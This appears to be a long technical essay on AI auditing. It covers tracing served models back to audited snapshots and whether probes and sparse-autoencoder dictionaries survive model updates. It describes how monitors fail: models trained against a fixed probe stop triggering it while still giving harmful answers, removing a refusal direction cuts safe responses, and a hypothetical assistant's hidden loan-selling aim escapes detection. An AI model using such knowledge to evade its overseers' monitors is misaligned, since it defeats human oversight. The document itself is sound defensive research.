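Requests to the same version string can get very different responses depending on how they are sent. *the name is not the model*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an experiment that sent the same 100 harmful requests to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` directly through Google and through OpenRouter, at the same time and with the same system prompt. A panel of eleven AI graders judged that the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

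The author then used OpenRouter to compare two routes that reported the same dated string, `gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219`. One still complied far more often than the other. Results for that string also changed over time. By a cruder measure, five runs over twelve days produced 57, 57, 35, 39 and 19 compliant responses. Sampling noise is roughly ten points either way in a single run, so it can't explain the fall from 57 to 19.

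One author ran this test on one model through one intermediary, OpenRouter, which also supplied the labels for the two routes. The author suspects that a hidden prompt or policy layer caused the difference between the routes, and does not claim that the weights differed. Turning off Google's adjustable safety filters had almost no effect. If that suspicion is right, an interpretability audit of the weights could be accurate for both routes and still poorly predict how either one responds to a harmful request.

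### The paper trail from audit to product

Providers could save outsiders much of this investigation by publishing which snapshot they evaluated and which one they serve. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored the public documentation of nine companies that offer their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They looked for a chain of custody, meaning an unbroken, checkable link from a published safety evaluation to the model that answers requests.

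All nine companies use version identifiers of some kind, and seven publish quantitative safety results. But none lets an outsider match an API response to the evaluation of the snapshot that produced it. None ties its content policy to particular model versions. Only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. Of the seven companies that also run a chatbot, none discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

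Only Anthropic names the evaluated snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall count this as partial. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 (the document that reports its safety tests), Anthropic ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot. However, some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores among several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means some numbers do not describe the model on sale.

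OpenAI's forty-page GPT-5 system card reports detailed safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but does not specify which dated snapshot was tested. A customer who has pinned the API snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07` therefore does not know whether the scores apply to it.

An outsider has more to check when another company hosts the model. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which hosts the same weights, does not. Lower precision changes the activations at least slightly, so someone who wants to use a probe on a hosted model has reason to ask the host what precision it uses.

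Contracts can also discourage outsiders from checking. Abraham and Bucknall read the terms of six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking. Cohere's terms do so explicitly, while the other five have broader clauses against building competing products that might also cover benchmarking. An academic auditor would probably be safe in practice, but a rival laboratory might not be.

One person did the scoring, and a co-author then audited the evidence. The scores measure what an outsider can see, so a company with excellent internal records of its snapshots could still score zero. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a separate paper from the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, likewise found that none of the seven developers and six hosts it examined documents the full chain. In its tests, deployed models behaved differently depending on the endpoint, language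 and date, and outsiders could not determine why without a link to a specific evaluated snapshot.

### The history of `deepseek-chat`

An alias can point to many different models over time, even when the provider documents every change. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the Chinese developer upgraded `deepseek-chat` to DeepSeek-V2-0517 on 17 May 2024. By 1 December 2025, it had moved the name nine more times, through versions of V2, V2.5, V3 and V3.1 to V3.2. On 24 April 2026, it announced that the name now pointed to V4-Flash with reasoning mode off, and that it would discontinue the name on 24 July.

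That makes eleven models in less than two years. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus was served under the name for only a week, from 22 to 29 September 2025, and few auditors could have examined its internals and written a report in that time.

DeepSeek announced each of these updates in its log with a version and a date, but a customer who never read the log would have seen no error.

DeepSeek has also changed the models behind its newer names. On 31 July 2026, it updated `deepseek-v4-flash` to a version with the same architecture and size but different post-training. An old probe would therefore still have run without an error, even though the model's aims might have changed. Since September, DeepSeek has routed requests for that name to V4.1 Flash, part of a new model family.

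### Fingerprints and secure hardware

A content hash, a short string computed from a file, would make a better label than a name, because changing even one number in the file gives a completely different string. The hosting company Replicate identifies model versions by 64-character IDs, which Abraham and Bucknall call the strongest link between name and model in their sample. An auditor can put the ID in the report, and a customer can later request that exact version. However, customers call the models that Replicate designates as official by name alone, and even with an ID, they have to trust Replicate to run the version they requested.

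Secure hardware reduces how much customers have to trust the host. The chip runs the model in a protected area, measures the software loaded there, and signs the measurement with a key that the operator cannot extract. The customer compares the signed measurement with the expected one. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026), a survey on GitHub, describes Nvidia's recent chips as the practical way to do this. It also mentions Tinfoil's Modelwrap, a product that ties a fingerprint of the weights to the measurement.

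Hardware attestation can in principle also cover the system prompt and filters, if the provider loads them inside the protected area and includes them in the measurement. A prompt sent in from outside would not be covered. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Nvidia does not promise that its H100 chip will resist sophisticated physical attacks. The provider, who is the party under suspicion, usually has physical access to the machine or rents it from someone who does.

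### Proofs that a given model wrote an answer

*TOPLOC* (2025) describes one way to check the computation itself. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's activations with each answer. A verifier, who needs a copy of the weights, runs the same text through the model and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. The check takes fairly little compute, but it is statistical. An interpretability auditor who kept access to the audited weights would be well placed to run it, but the bank would not.

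A cryptographic proof removes the need for a copy. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives the statement to be proved as

y = F(W, x, r)

where y is the output, W the weights, x the prompt and r the random seed for choosing words. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes W. It then attaches a proof to each answer, and anyone can check the proof against the commitment without seeing W.

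Until recently, these proofs were far too slow to be practical. *DiFR* (2025) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, takes 986 seconds to commit and 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Repeating that for each token of a 2,000-token answer would take more than a month. Solberg's system proves a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-weight model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens.

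A customer could ask for proofs of a random sample of answers rather than all of them. Suppose Juniper's developer secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests. If the bank picked 300 past answers at random and demanded proofs, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one answer from the wrong model. The developer must not be able to predict which answers the bank will pick. At Solberg's price, the 300 proofs would cost about $19. Proofs for a frontier model would cost more.

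On 2 November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a system that also keeps the weights secret. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. According to Solberg's comparison of the two systems, Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion weights, so the method now works at a scale much closer to commercial models. But each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and by default checks only one token of the answer. Solberg's proofs cover whole replies, but each one leaks a little information, and about 20,000 of them would expose a closed model's weights.

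Some proofs are faster but give weaker guarantees. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a model's entire computation in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove the same 7-billion-weight model. The protocol is faster because it replaces standard cryptographic assumptions with the assumption that different models produce distinguishable activations.

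Ordinary models use arithmetic whose rounding varies with the hardware and workload, so there is no single answer for an exact proof to establish. Solberg and Anthropic both replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. In one of Solberg's tests, the whole-number version's most probable next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The proofs apply only if the provider serves this version, so the auditor should examine it too, or at least confirm that concept readers for the original still work on it.

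### What each method covers

These proofs show which weights ran, but a customer's answer also depends on the system prompt, filters and routing. The system prompt is part of the input x, so if the developer keeps it secret, the bank cannot check a proof that requires the full prompt. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove answers without revealing hidden prompts, but parts of the design are unfinished, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

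A filter that replaces Juniper's answer with a refusal acts outside F, so the refusal would arrive without a valid proof. A reply would also lack a valid proof if a router sent the message to another model. In either case, the bank could tell that the reply had not come from the audited weights, but not where it had come from.

| Method | Weights | System prompt | Filters and routing |
|---|---|---|---|
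| Log probabilities or border inputs | Detects changes, but not their cause | Detects changes that affect the test prompts | Misses filters and routes that the test prompts do not trigger |
| Content hash | Identifies the version, if the host is honest | Only if the hashed package contains it | Only if the hashed package contains them |
| Secure hardware | Yes, if the measurement includes them | Yes, if the measurement includes it | Only inside the protected area |
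| Activation fingerprint | Statistical match to the verifier's copy | The verifier must know it | Can reveal that another model answered |
| Cryptographic proof | Exact match to the commitment | The verifier must know it, or the proof must handle hidden prompts | A refusal or a rerouted answer has no valid proof |

None of these methods connects an answer to an audit unless the auditor records the right identifier during the audit. This is easy for an open model because anyone can recompute Solberg's commitment from the published weights. For a closed model, the auditor would have to confirm, on the developer's premises, that the public commitment belongs to the same file that the concept readers examined. The auditor could also record log probabilities and border inputs from the audited snapshot that day. A bank that starts monitoring three months after the audit can detect later changes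 but can't tell whether the model had already changed.

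## Does a probe trained before an update still work after it?

Suppose the bank establishes that Juniper's weights changed in June. The bank's distress probe, trained on the March snapshot, still returns a score for every message. Replacing it would mean labelling new messages, recording their activations and validating the new probe, so the bank wants to know whether the old one is good enough. Some developers face the same question. Bakker and Louizos (2026) point out in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* that developers already run probes on public models to catch misuse.

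### What a rotation does to the score

Without the scale κ, a probe's score for an activation x is w·x + b, so an update can move activations far in directions perpendicular to w without changing any scores.

Picture the activations of distressed customers and of everyone else as two round clouds of equal size, with w pointing from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Let d be the distance between the centres, in units of the clouds' spread. If both clouds are Gaussian, then

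AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With d = 2, the AUC is 0.92.

If the June update rotates the line between the centres by an angle θ and changes nothing else, the centres are only d cos θ apart along the old w, while the spread is the same as before. At 30 degrees, cos θ is 0.87, so the separation along w falls to 87% of its earlier value. In the example, d falls from 2 to 1.73 and the AUC from 0.92 to 0.89. The AUC would not drop by 0.05 until the angle reached about 37 degrees, and at 90 degrees the probe would do no better than chance.

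Experiments on real models show that updates do more than rotate their internal representations, so an auditor can't calculate how much worse a probe will perform from the angle of rotation alone.

### Twelve updates and four probes

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then froze the probes while the models changed. One probe detected harmful requests, one detected personal data, and one detected high-stakes situations, using synthetic prompts. The fourth, which Duan calls the refusal probe, used XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound alarming, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

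Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which makes a model cheaper to run by lowering its numerical precision. Three used LoRA to train small add-ons, one for following instructions, one for refusing unsafe requests and one for removing personal data from text. Three more merged those add-ons into the model's weights. The last used QLoRA, which trains an add-on for a model that is already quantized.

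Duan compared each probe's AUC on the same test prompts before and after the update, at six layers and with five versions of every probe. Three of the quantized models did not exist for Gemma, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells. Before the main run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.

Quantization caused a large drop in about 2% of cells, compared with 43% for LoRA, whether or not Duan had merged the add-on, and 54% for QLoRA. Fine-tuning also pushed the AUC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable, in about 14% of cells, while quantization never did. The 4-bit format that QLoRA uses was fairly harmless by itself, so the extra damage seems to come from training on top of it.

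Results varied at least as much between probes as between updates. The table gives Duan's results for each probe across all the updates. Recall is the share of real cases that a probe detects, measured here with the threshold set so that 1% of the other prompts cause a false alarm.

| Probe | Median AUC before | Cells with a large drop | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
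| Personal data | 0.848 | 57% | −0.089 | −7 points |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | −0.024 | −10 points |
| High stakes | 0.983 | 21% | −0.014 | −12 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 8% | −0.005 | −3 points |

These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning, because a third of the cells are quantization cells, which account for only 16 of the 768 large drops. The personal-data probe accounts for 360 of the 768, so at least 82% of its fine-tuning cells must have had a large drop, compared with at most 12% for the refusal probe.

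The refusal probe held up even though one of the add-ons trained the models to refuse. The personal-data probe did worst when the models were trained on personal data. Duan offers two possible reasons. Specific details such as an address may lie along directions in which activations vary little, and fine-tuning could easily shift those directions. The privacy add-on and its merged copy also retrained the behaviour that the probe was reading.

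The evidence is narrower than the number of cells makes it look, because the cells come from only 21 updated models and all the fine-tuning results come from eight separately trained add-ons. Duan trained the safety add-on with three different random seeds and got similar losses, so one unlucky training run doesn't explain them. But the original models are small, and two are too few to show how much the rates vary from model to model.

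Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. For a type of update the predictor had not seen, its ranking of the losses had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking, against 0.58 for the best simple lookup table. For an unseen model, the predictor barely beat the table (0.67 against 0.64). An auditor with limited time could use such a ranking to decide which probes to check first, but would still have to check them.

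### Four model families where the probe held up

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the independent researcher Marios Tsatsos tested what look like much heavier updates and found almost no loss. Tsatsos started from four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, three from the Qwen family and one from Llama. Each had two successors, its developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek's stronger model R1.

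Tsatsos trained a probe on each base model with XSTest and applied it unchanged to both successors, testing only on types of prompt not used in training. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. The probe's AUC started between 0.88 and 0.93 and changed by −0.011 to +0.027. On OR-Bench, a separate set of prompts, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

The size of the angle did not predict the change in AUC. Under distillation, 38 control directions unrelated to safety turned about as far as the safety direction did. The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, while the cosine rule predicted 82% to 86%. A trained w need not point exactly from one cloud's centre to the other's, so part of the turn may have been at right angles to w. Among the chat models, the probes kept more separation than the rule predicted in two families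 and less in two others, so this pattern is tentative at best.

Although the old probes' AUC held steady, a fresh probe trained on the successor scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher in all eight cases. The old probes fit the successors less well, but the successors had also become slightly easier to probe, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The experiment can't rule out moderate losses. XSTest has only 450 prompts, and for one distilled model the 95% interval extended to −0.045, close to Duan's cut-off for a large drop. Tsatsos considers even that interval too narrow.

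The experiment also provides little evidence about reinforcement learning, which is important in commercial post-training. Tsatsos looked at some models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, but their activations had barely changed, so they could not be used to test whether a probe still works after a substantial change.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the probes were detecting different things. Duan's refusal probe, which used the same prompts as Tsatsos's probes, was the stable one. Most of Duan's large drops were in probes for things other than refusal.

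Bakker and Louizos found that XSTest probes can go stale after fine-tuning. They trained the probes on two Qwen2.5 models, including the 7-billion-weight one that Duan had used, and then fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The probes' AUC fell by 0.048 to 0.081 on the larger model and by 0.080 to 0.098 on the smaller one. The same kind of probe on the same model had mostly survived Duan's refusal training. Quantization again did less harm, lowering AUC by less than 0.005 on the larger model and by 0.02 to 0.04 on the smaller one.

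The choice of layer probably explains little of the difference in results. Duan and Bakker and Louizos used six fixed layers, some good and some bad, while Tsatsos picked the layer that worked best on the training prompts. But Tsatsos also tried a simpler probe at every layer of every network, and the worst loss was 0.030.

Token position is a better candidate explanation. Duan read the last token of a prompt in chat format, just before the model starts its reply. Tsatsos averaged the last eight tokens of a prompt without chat format. Training a model to refuse changes how its replies begin, so it could plausibly disturb the last position more than the words before it. Neither experiment tested this directly.

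The amount of training in an update is a poor guide to whether a probe still works. Training on a few hundred examples of refusals damaged probes on two models, while training on 800,000 samples of reasoning left probes on four others nearly intact. To find out whether a particular probe survived a particular update, an auditor has to test it on labelled prompts.

A lower AUC doesn't prove the probe is stale. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.3-70B on invented documents. Truth probes fitted before the fine-tuning became worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Their AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on the Qwen model, but only to 0.82 on the Llama model.

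But the Qwen model itself had become less accurate. It now gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The probe may have been correctly reading beliefs that were wrong. Likewise, if the bank's distress probe performs worse in June, Juniper itself might have become worse at recognising distress.

### What a steady AUC can hide

AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but the bank uses only one, probably one that produces few false alarms. In the two-cloud example, a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary messages catches 64% of the distressed customers. After a 30-degree turn, with the threshold reset to flag 5% of ordinary messages again, the probe catches 53%. AUC falls by only 0.03, but the probe misses another tenth of the distressed customers.

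Duan's high-stakes probe shows the same thing. Its median loss of AUC was 0.014, which looks negligible, but its median loss of recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 12 percentage points. All four probes lost recall, though the figures are noisy. Each test set had at most about 150 negative prompts, so the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate depends on the one or two that score highest.

The bank could miss more distressed customers if it keeps its old threshold after the update. Suppose the update lowers every score by one standard deviation. The ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.92, but the old threshold now catches 26% of distressed customers instead of 64%.

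Scores can also drift the other way. With the same threshold, Tsatsos's probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones, although the AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042.

A threshold can fail without an update. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but on the same base models it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The bank would therefore need to recheck its threshold on its customers' messages when either Juniper or the customers change.

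### How to repair a stale probe

In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The models still encoded what the old probes had been trained to detect, but in a slightly different direction. Retraining needs labelled examples, but Duan also found a repair that doesn't need them.

To repair the probe, the auditor translates new activations back into the old coordinates. The auditor runs the same unlabelled prompts through both snapshots and records two activations for each prompt, xᵢ from the old snapshot and x′ᵢ from the new one. The auditor then fits a matrix A that maps each x′ᵢ as close as possible to xᵢ, for example by minimising the sum of ‖A x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖². The old probe's score for a new activation x′ is then w·(A x′) + b.

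In the earlier example with two coordinates, a message from a distressed customer produced (2, 0) in March and (0, 2) in June. Once A has been fitted to enough pairs, without labels for which customers were distressed, it turns (0, 2) back into (2, 0), and the probe returns 2 again.

Duan tested this realignment on 216 cells, fitting a separate map for each model, update and layer. In 105 of them, the probe had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment repaired all the other 111 by a lenient standard, which required recovering half the lost AUC or bringing the AUC back above 0.70. Typical results were much better. The personal-data probe returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally, and the probe for harmful requests ended slightly above its original level. When Duan shuffled the pairs or used a random rotation, the probes got much worse, so the improvement depended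 on matching the right activations.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found the same pattern in small models still in training. Old probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and a map fitted without labels restored them in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered about half of the loss. Recovering the rest required stretching or skewing the space in roughly 16 to 64 dimensions, which is another reason not to rely on the 30-degree calculation.

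Some probes stay accurate for longer during training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (Liu, Lun and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on earlier checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 could still predict which tasks later checkpoints would solve. However, the best probes were small neural networks, and they predicted success at tasks such as mathematics and coding, which is very different from predicting a safety property.

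Realignment requires the old snapshot, or at least its saved activations on a set of prompts that can be run again. If the developer retires the March snapshot and nobody has saved its activations, the auditor has no pairs of old and new activations to fit. An auditor can easily avoid this by storing those activations during the audit.

No map can restore information that the model no longer encodes. Dingeto also trained models so that their activations resembled reconstructions of those activations. This erased content, and even new probes failed, although the models predicted text as well as before. Only training a new probe on labelled data can distinguish this loss from ordinary drift.

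### Probes designed to survive a change

Bakker and Louizos instead build a probe that depends less on any one model's coordinates. They choose a few hundred reference prompts, called anchors, and describe each new message by the angles between its activation and those of the anchors. They train the probe on these angles rather than on the activation itself. Their main version joins the activations from several layers before measuring the angles.

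After the same refusal training that damaged the ordinary probes, these anchored probes lost at most 0.012 of AUC on the larger Qwen model and 0.033 to 0.042 on the smaller one. The anchors may not explain all of this robustness, because combining layers also seems to matter a lot. Anchored probes that read one layer at a time did worse than ordinary probes in every fine-tuning test on the larger model. The comparison does not include an ordinary probe that reads all six layers together, so it does not isolate the effect of the anchors.

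An anchored probe also works when the new model is a different size, because the list has one entry per anchor regardless of the activations' length. This would help the bank if Juniper's developer replaced the whole model. Bakker and Louizos moved probes for unsafe replies between six models from different families. On one dataset, the moved probes reached an AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for anchored probes trained on the model itself. Ordinary probes for trivia questions performed at chance when they moved them between a Llama and a Mistral model with activations of the same length.

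The method can also fail completely. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a maths problem scored 0.52 when moved to GPT-OSS-20B. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself scored 0.79, so the model contained the information but the moved probe did not detect it. The moved probe would still have given every problem a confident-looking score, and the bank would have needed labelled examples to discover that the scores were worthless.

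### When a developer trains against the probe

The updates described so far disturbed probes by accident, but a developer can also use a probe's score as a training signal, for example by penalising a model whenever the probe detects harmful content. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. When the researchers left the probe fixed, the models soon stopped triggering it but kept giving harmful answers.

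After training, a new probe could still tell harmful and harmless activations apart about as well as before, but both groups had moved to the side of the threshold that the old probe counts as safe. In principle, then, the old probe could still score harmful activations above harmless ones but never flag any of them.

When the researchers kept refitting the probe as the model changed, harmful answers became much rarer, and new probes still worked afterwards. Some of the drop came from garbled replies, particularly in one of the two models they trained to be harmless. Still, this is decent evidence that using probes in training doesn't have to make them useless for auditing.

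An auditor should ask whether the developer trained against the audit's probe or a similar one. If so, a lack of alarms from the old probe provides almost no evidence about the new snapshot.

### Why this says little about goals

Most of these probes detect properties of a prompt, such as whether it is harmful or contains personal data. People can label such properties without knowing anything about the model, so these probes are easy to check after an update. Duan also tried probes on models' responses, in 12 cells, and their AUC fell by 0.082, compared with 0.030 for the probes on prompts. The test was small, but it suggests that results for prompts may overstate how well probes for a model's behavior work after an update.

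None of these experiments tests a probe for a goal. If the auditor had one for Juniper's suspected aim of selling loans, they could not label examples from the June snapshot to test it on, because nobody knows when Juniper is pursuing that aim. Realignment would not need labels, but it can only translate June's activations into March's coordinates. If the aim first appeared in June, the March snapshot may have had no direction for it, and the probe could miss it even after perfect realignment.

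These probe tests also don't cover models with more than 70 billion weights, and most of the models tested have fewer than 15 billion. The old probes for truth held up better on Llama-3.3-70B than on Qwen3-14B, which is mildly encouraging, but two models from different families don't establish a trend.

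## Do dictionaries of a model's concepts carry over to the next version?

A probe detects one property that the auditor chose in advance. An auditor looking for an aim that nobody suspected needs a broader tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, which lists the features present in each activation. Suppose an auditor trained one on Juniper's March snapshot and spent weeks checking its labels. The auditor can reuse that work in June only if the March dictionary still fits the model.

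### How a dictionary reads an activation

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, use a common design called a TopK autoencoder. Given an activation h, the encoder computes

z = TopK(E(h − b) + c)

Each row of E works like a small probe that scores one feature. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder produces the reconstruction ĥ = b + Dz, as in other sparse autoencoders. Both b and c are learned constants. Galichin and colleagues' dictionaries have 65,536 features and use k = 100. Other designs give each feature its own threshold instead of fixing the number of active features.

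When features have similar scores, a small change in the activation can change which ones are listed. Suppose Juniper's dictionary keeps the two highest-scoring features for each token, and in March the scores are 4.1 for "overdraft", 2.3 for "apology" and 2.2 for "loan products". The list then contains "overdraft" and "apology". If the June update changes the activation slightly, raising the score for "loan products" to 2.4, that feature replaces "apology".

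After an update, the auditor needs to check whether ĥ is still close to h. A common measure is the share of variance left unexplained, which is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖² divided by the average of ‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the mean activation. The auditor also needs to check whether a label such as "loan products" still describes what activates the feature and how it affects Juniper's answers. The label may no longer fit even if ĥ is close to h, because the dictionary may be rebuilding the new activations from a different set of features.

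### Does the old dictionary still rebuild the activations?

A dictionary of a model's concepts usually carries over to the next version, at least in small models. Most of the evidence comes from applying a base model's dictionary to the developer's chat version of that model, which tests the effect of all the post-training at once.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* summarises an early test, run by Connor Kissane and colleagues in 2024, of whether a base model's dictionary works on its chat version. They replaced a layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word survived. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The approach failed on the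 first version of Gemma 2B, where the base model's dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

Galichin and colleagues tested six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion weights, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat text, with the base model unchanged, increased the variance the dictionaries left unexplained by about 5%. Switching to the chat model as well added another 2% to 3%. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little in either step, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' training data.

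So most of the loss came from the text rather than the new weights. If the March dictionary reconstructs June's messages less well, the bank's auditor should run the same messages through the March snapshot before attributing the drop to the update.

Reinforcement learning also did fairly little damage to a dictionary for one small model. In *SAEPO*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and froze it while they trained the model to solve mathematics or programming problems. They then ran the same texts through the original and trained models. On mathematics, the average cosine similarity between an activation and its reconstruction fell from 0.957 to between 0.932 and 0.940, and on code it fell by less than 0.01. The drop to 0.932 is larger than it looks, because the share of the activation's squared length that the reconstruction misses grew from roughly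 8% to 13%.

Zhao and colleagues also report that 94.3% to 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still among the top 1,000 afterwards. This is good news about common features, but the overlap measures only how often they fire. A feature that fired on budgeting advice in March and on loan offers equally often in June would count as unchanged. The top 1,000 are only 1.5% of the dictionary, and a feature for a rare but dangerous aim would probably not be among them.

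The training was also unusual. *SAEPO* uses the dictionary to assign credit to words in an answer, so the dictionary helped shape the model that it later reconstructed. Ordinary reinforcement learning, especially with rewards for personality or helpfulness, could have a different effect.

### Do the labels still mean the same thing?

Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through each base model and its chat version to see which features the dictionary used to reconstruct their activations. They looked only at tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the dictionary's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was, so the dictionary had captured much of what was new. But the active features often differed between the two models, and those active in both made up only 10% to 50% of those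 active in either. If each model had 100 active features, about 18 to 67 would be shared.

The researchers call this feature drift. They think fine-tuning mostly recombines concepts that the base model already has and rarely creates new ones. If they are right, an old dictionary still covers most of the fine-tuned model's concepts, but the auditor can't assume that a feature still appears in the same situations.

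Smaller updates can also change the list of features substantially. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task, and analyzed them with dictionaries Google had published for the original model. After 2,000 training examples on logical inference, activations at a late layer had a cosine similarity of 0.960 (about 16 degrees) with the original model's, while the lists of feature strengths had a similarity of 0.557 (about 56 degrees). After training on refusals, the similarities were 0.980 for the activations and 0.707 for the features.

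The true similarity is probably somewhere between these two measures. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* avoids interpreting raw cosines because a few coordinates with very large values dominate them, so the 0.960 may hide real change in the smaller coordinates. But close calls like the one between "apology" and "loan products" can lower the similarity of the lists without much change in what the model represents.

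Chopra also nudged the original activations in the main directions of change and recorded which features switched on or off. Some of these features were unrelated to the training task, so an auditor can't decide which labels to recheck from the topic of the new training data alone.

Feature drift matters most to an auditor when it affects features that control behaviour. Galichin and colleagues identified the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones in both the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. Only five features appeared on both lists. The researchers then used each list to approximate the direction that makes the chat model refuse, and removed that direction from the model. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's features, but only to about 70% with the base model's.

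An auditor who had monitored the base model's 64 features would have missed most of what controlled refusals in the chat model. But this result comes from only one small model, and some of the difference may come from the prompt format, because the researchers read the base model at a line break after the request and the chat model at the last token of its chat template.

The auditor can at least find out which features have drifted. *From Weights to Features* (2026) treats a frozen dictionary as a fixed coordinate system and defines the mean drift of feature i as

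driftᵢ = average of |zᵢ(new) − zᵢ(old)|

over the tokens of a fixed set of texts. Suppose "loan products" drifts by 1.5 on messages about money trouble, while most features drift by less than 0.1. The auditor should then look again at the texts that activate "loan products" and test what the feature does to Juniper's answers. This costs far less than relabelling the whole dictionary, but it works only if the fixed texts include the situations in which the model has changed.

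Compression also changes a model's weights, but without further training. Duan's probes mostly still worked after quantization, but rounding could still change which features activate when their scores are close, so the auditor should measure drift after compression too.

### How a new concept can go unnoticed

Even if fine-tuning rarely creates new concepts, the auditor may care most about the few it does create. For example, the June training might give Juniper a new concept, "this customer will accept any loan", whose direction is at right angles to every feature in the March dictionary.

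Suppose the activations have a variance of 100, and the dictionary normally leaves 20 of that unexplained. The new concept appears in one token in 500, where it adds a component with a squared length of 25. The dictionary misses all of it, so the average error rises by 25/500 = 0.05. The unexplained share goes from 20% to 20.05/100.05, or 20.04%. No auditor would notice this increase, particularly when replacing a base model with its chat version can add 2% or 3%.

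On the affected tokens, however, the error is 45 out of 125, or 36%. An auditor who looks at the tokens with the worst reconstructions as well as the average has a reasonable chance of finding the concept.

An auditor is less likely to notice a new concept if its direction overlaps with old features. The dictionary might then reconstruct much of the concept from the features labeled "loan products" and "gratitude". The reconstruction error would be low even on the affected tokens, and the auditor would see two familiar labels that suggest a satisfied customer.

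Experiments with artificial data support this worry. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of dictionary on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but one type, TopK, recovered only 43% of the true features, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. A new dictionary trained on the June snapshot could therefore miss a rare concept too.

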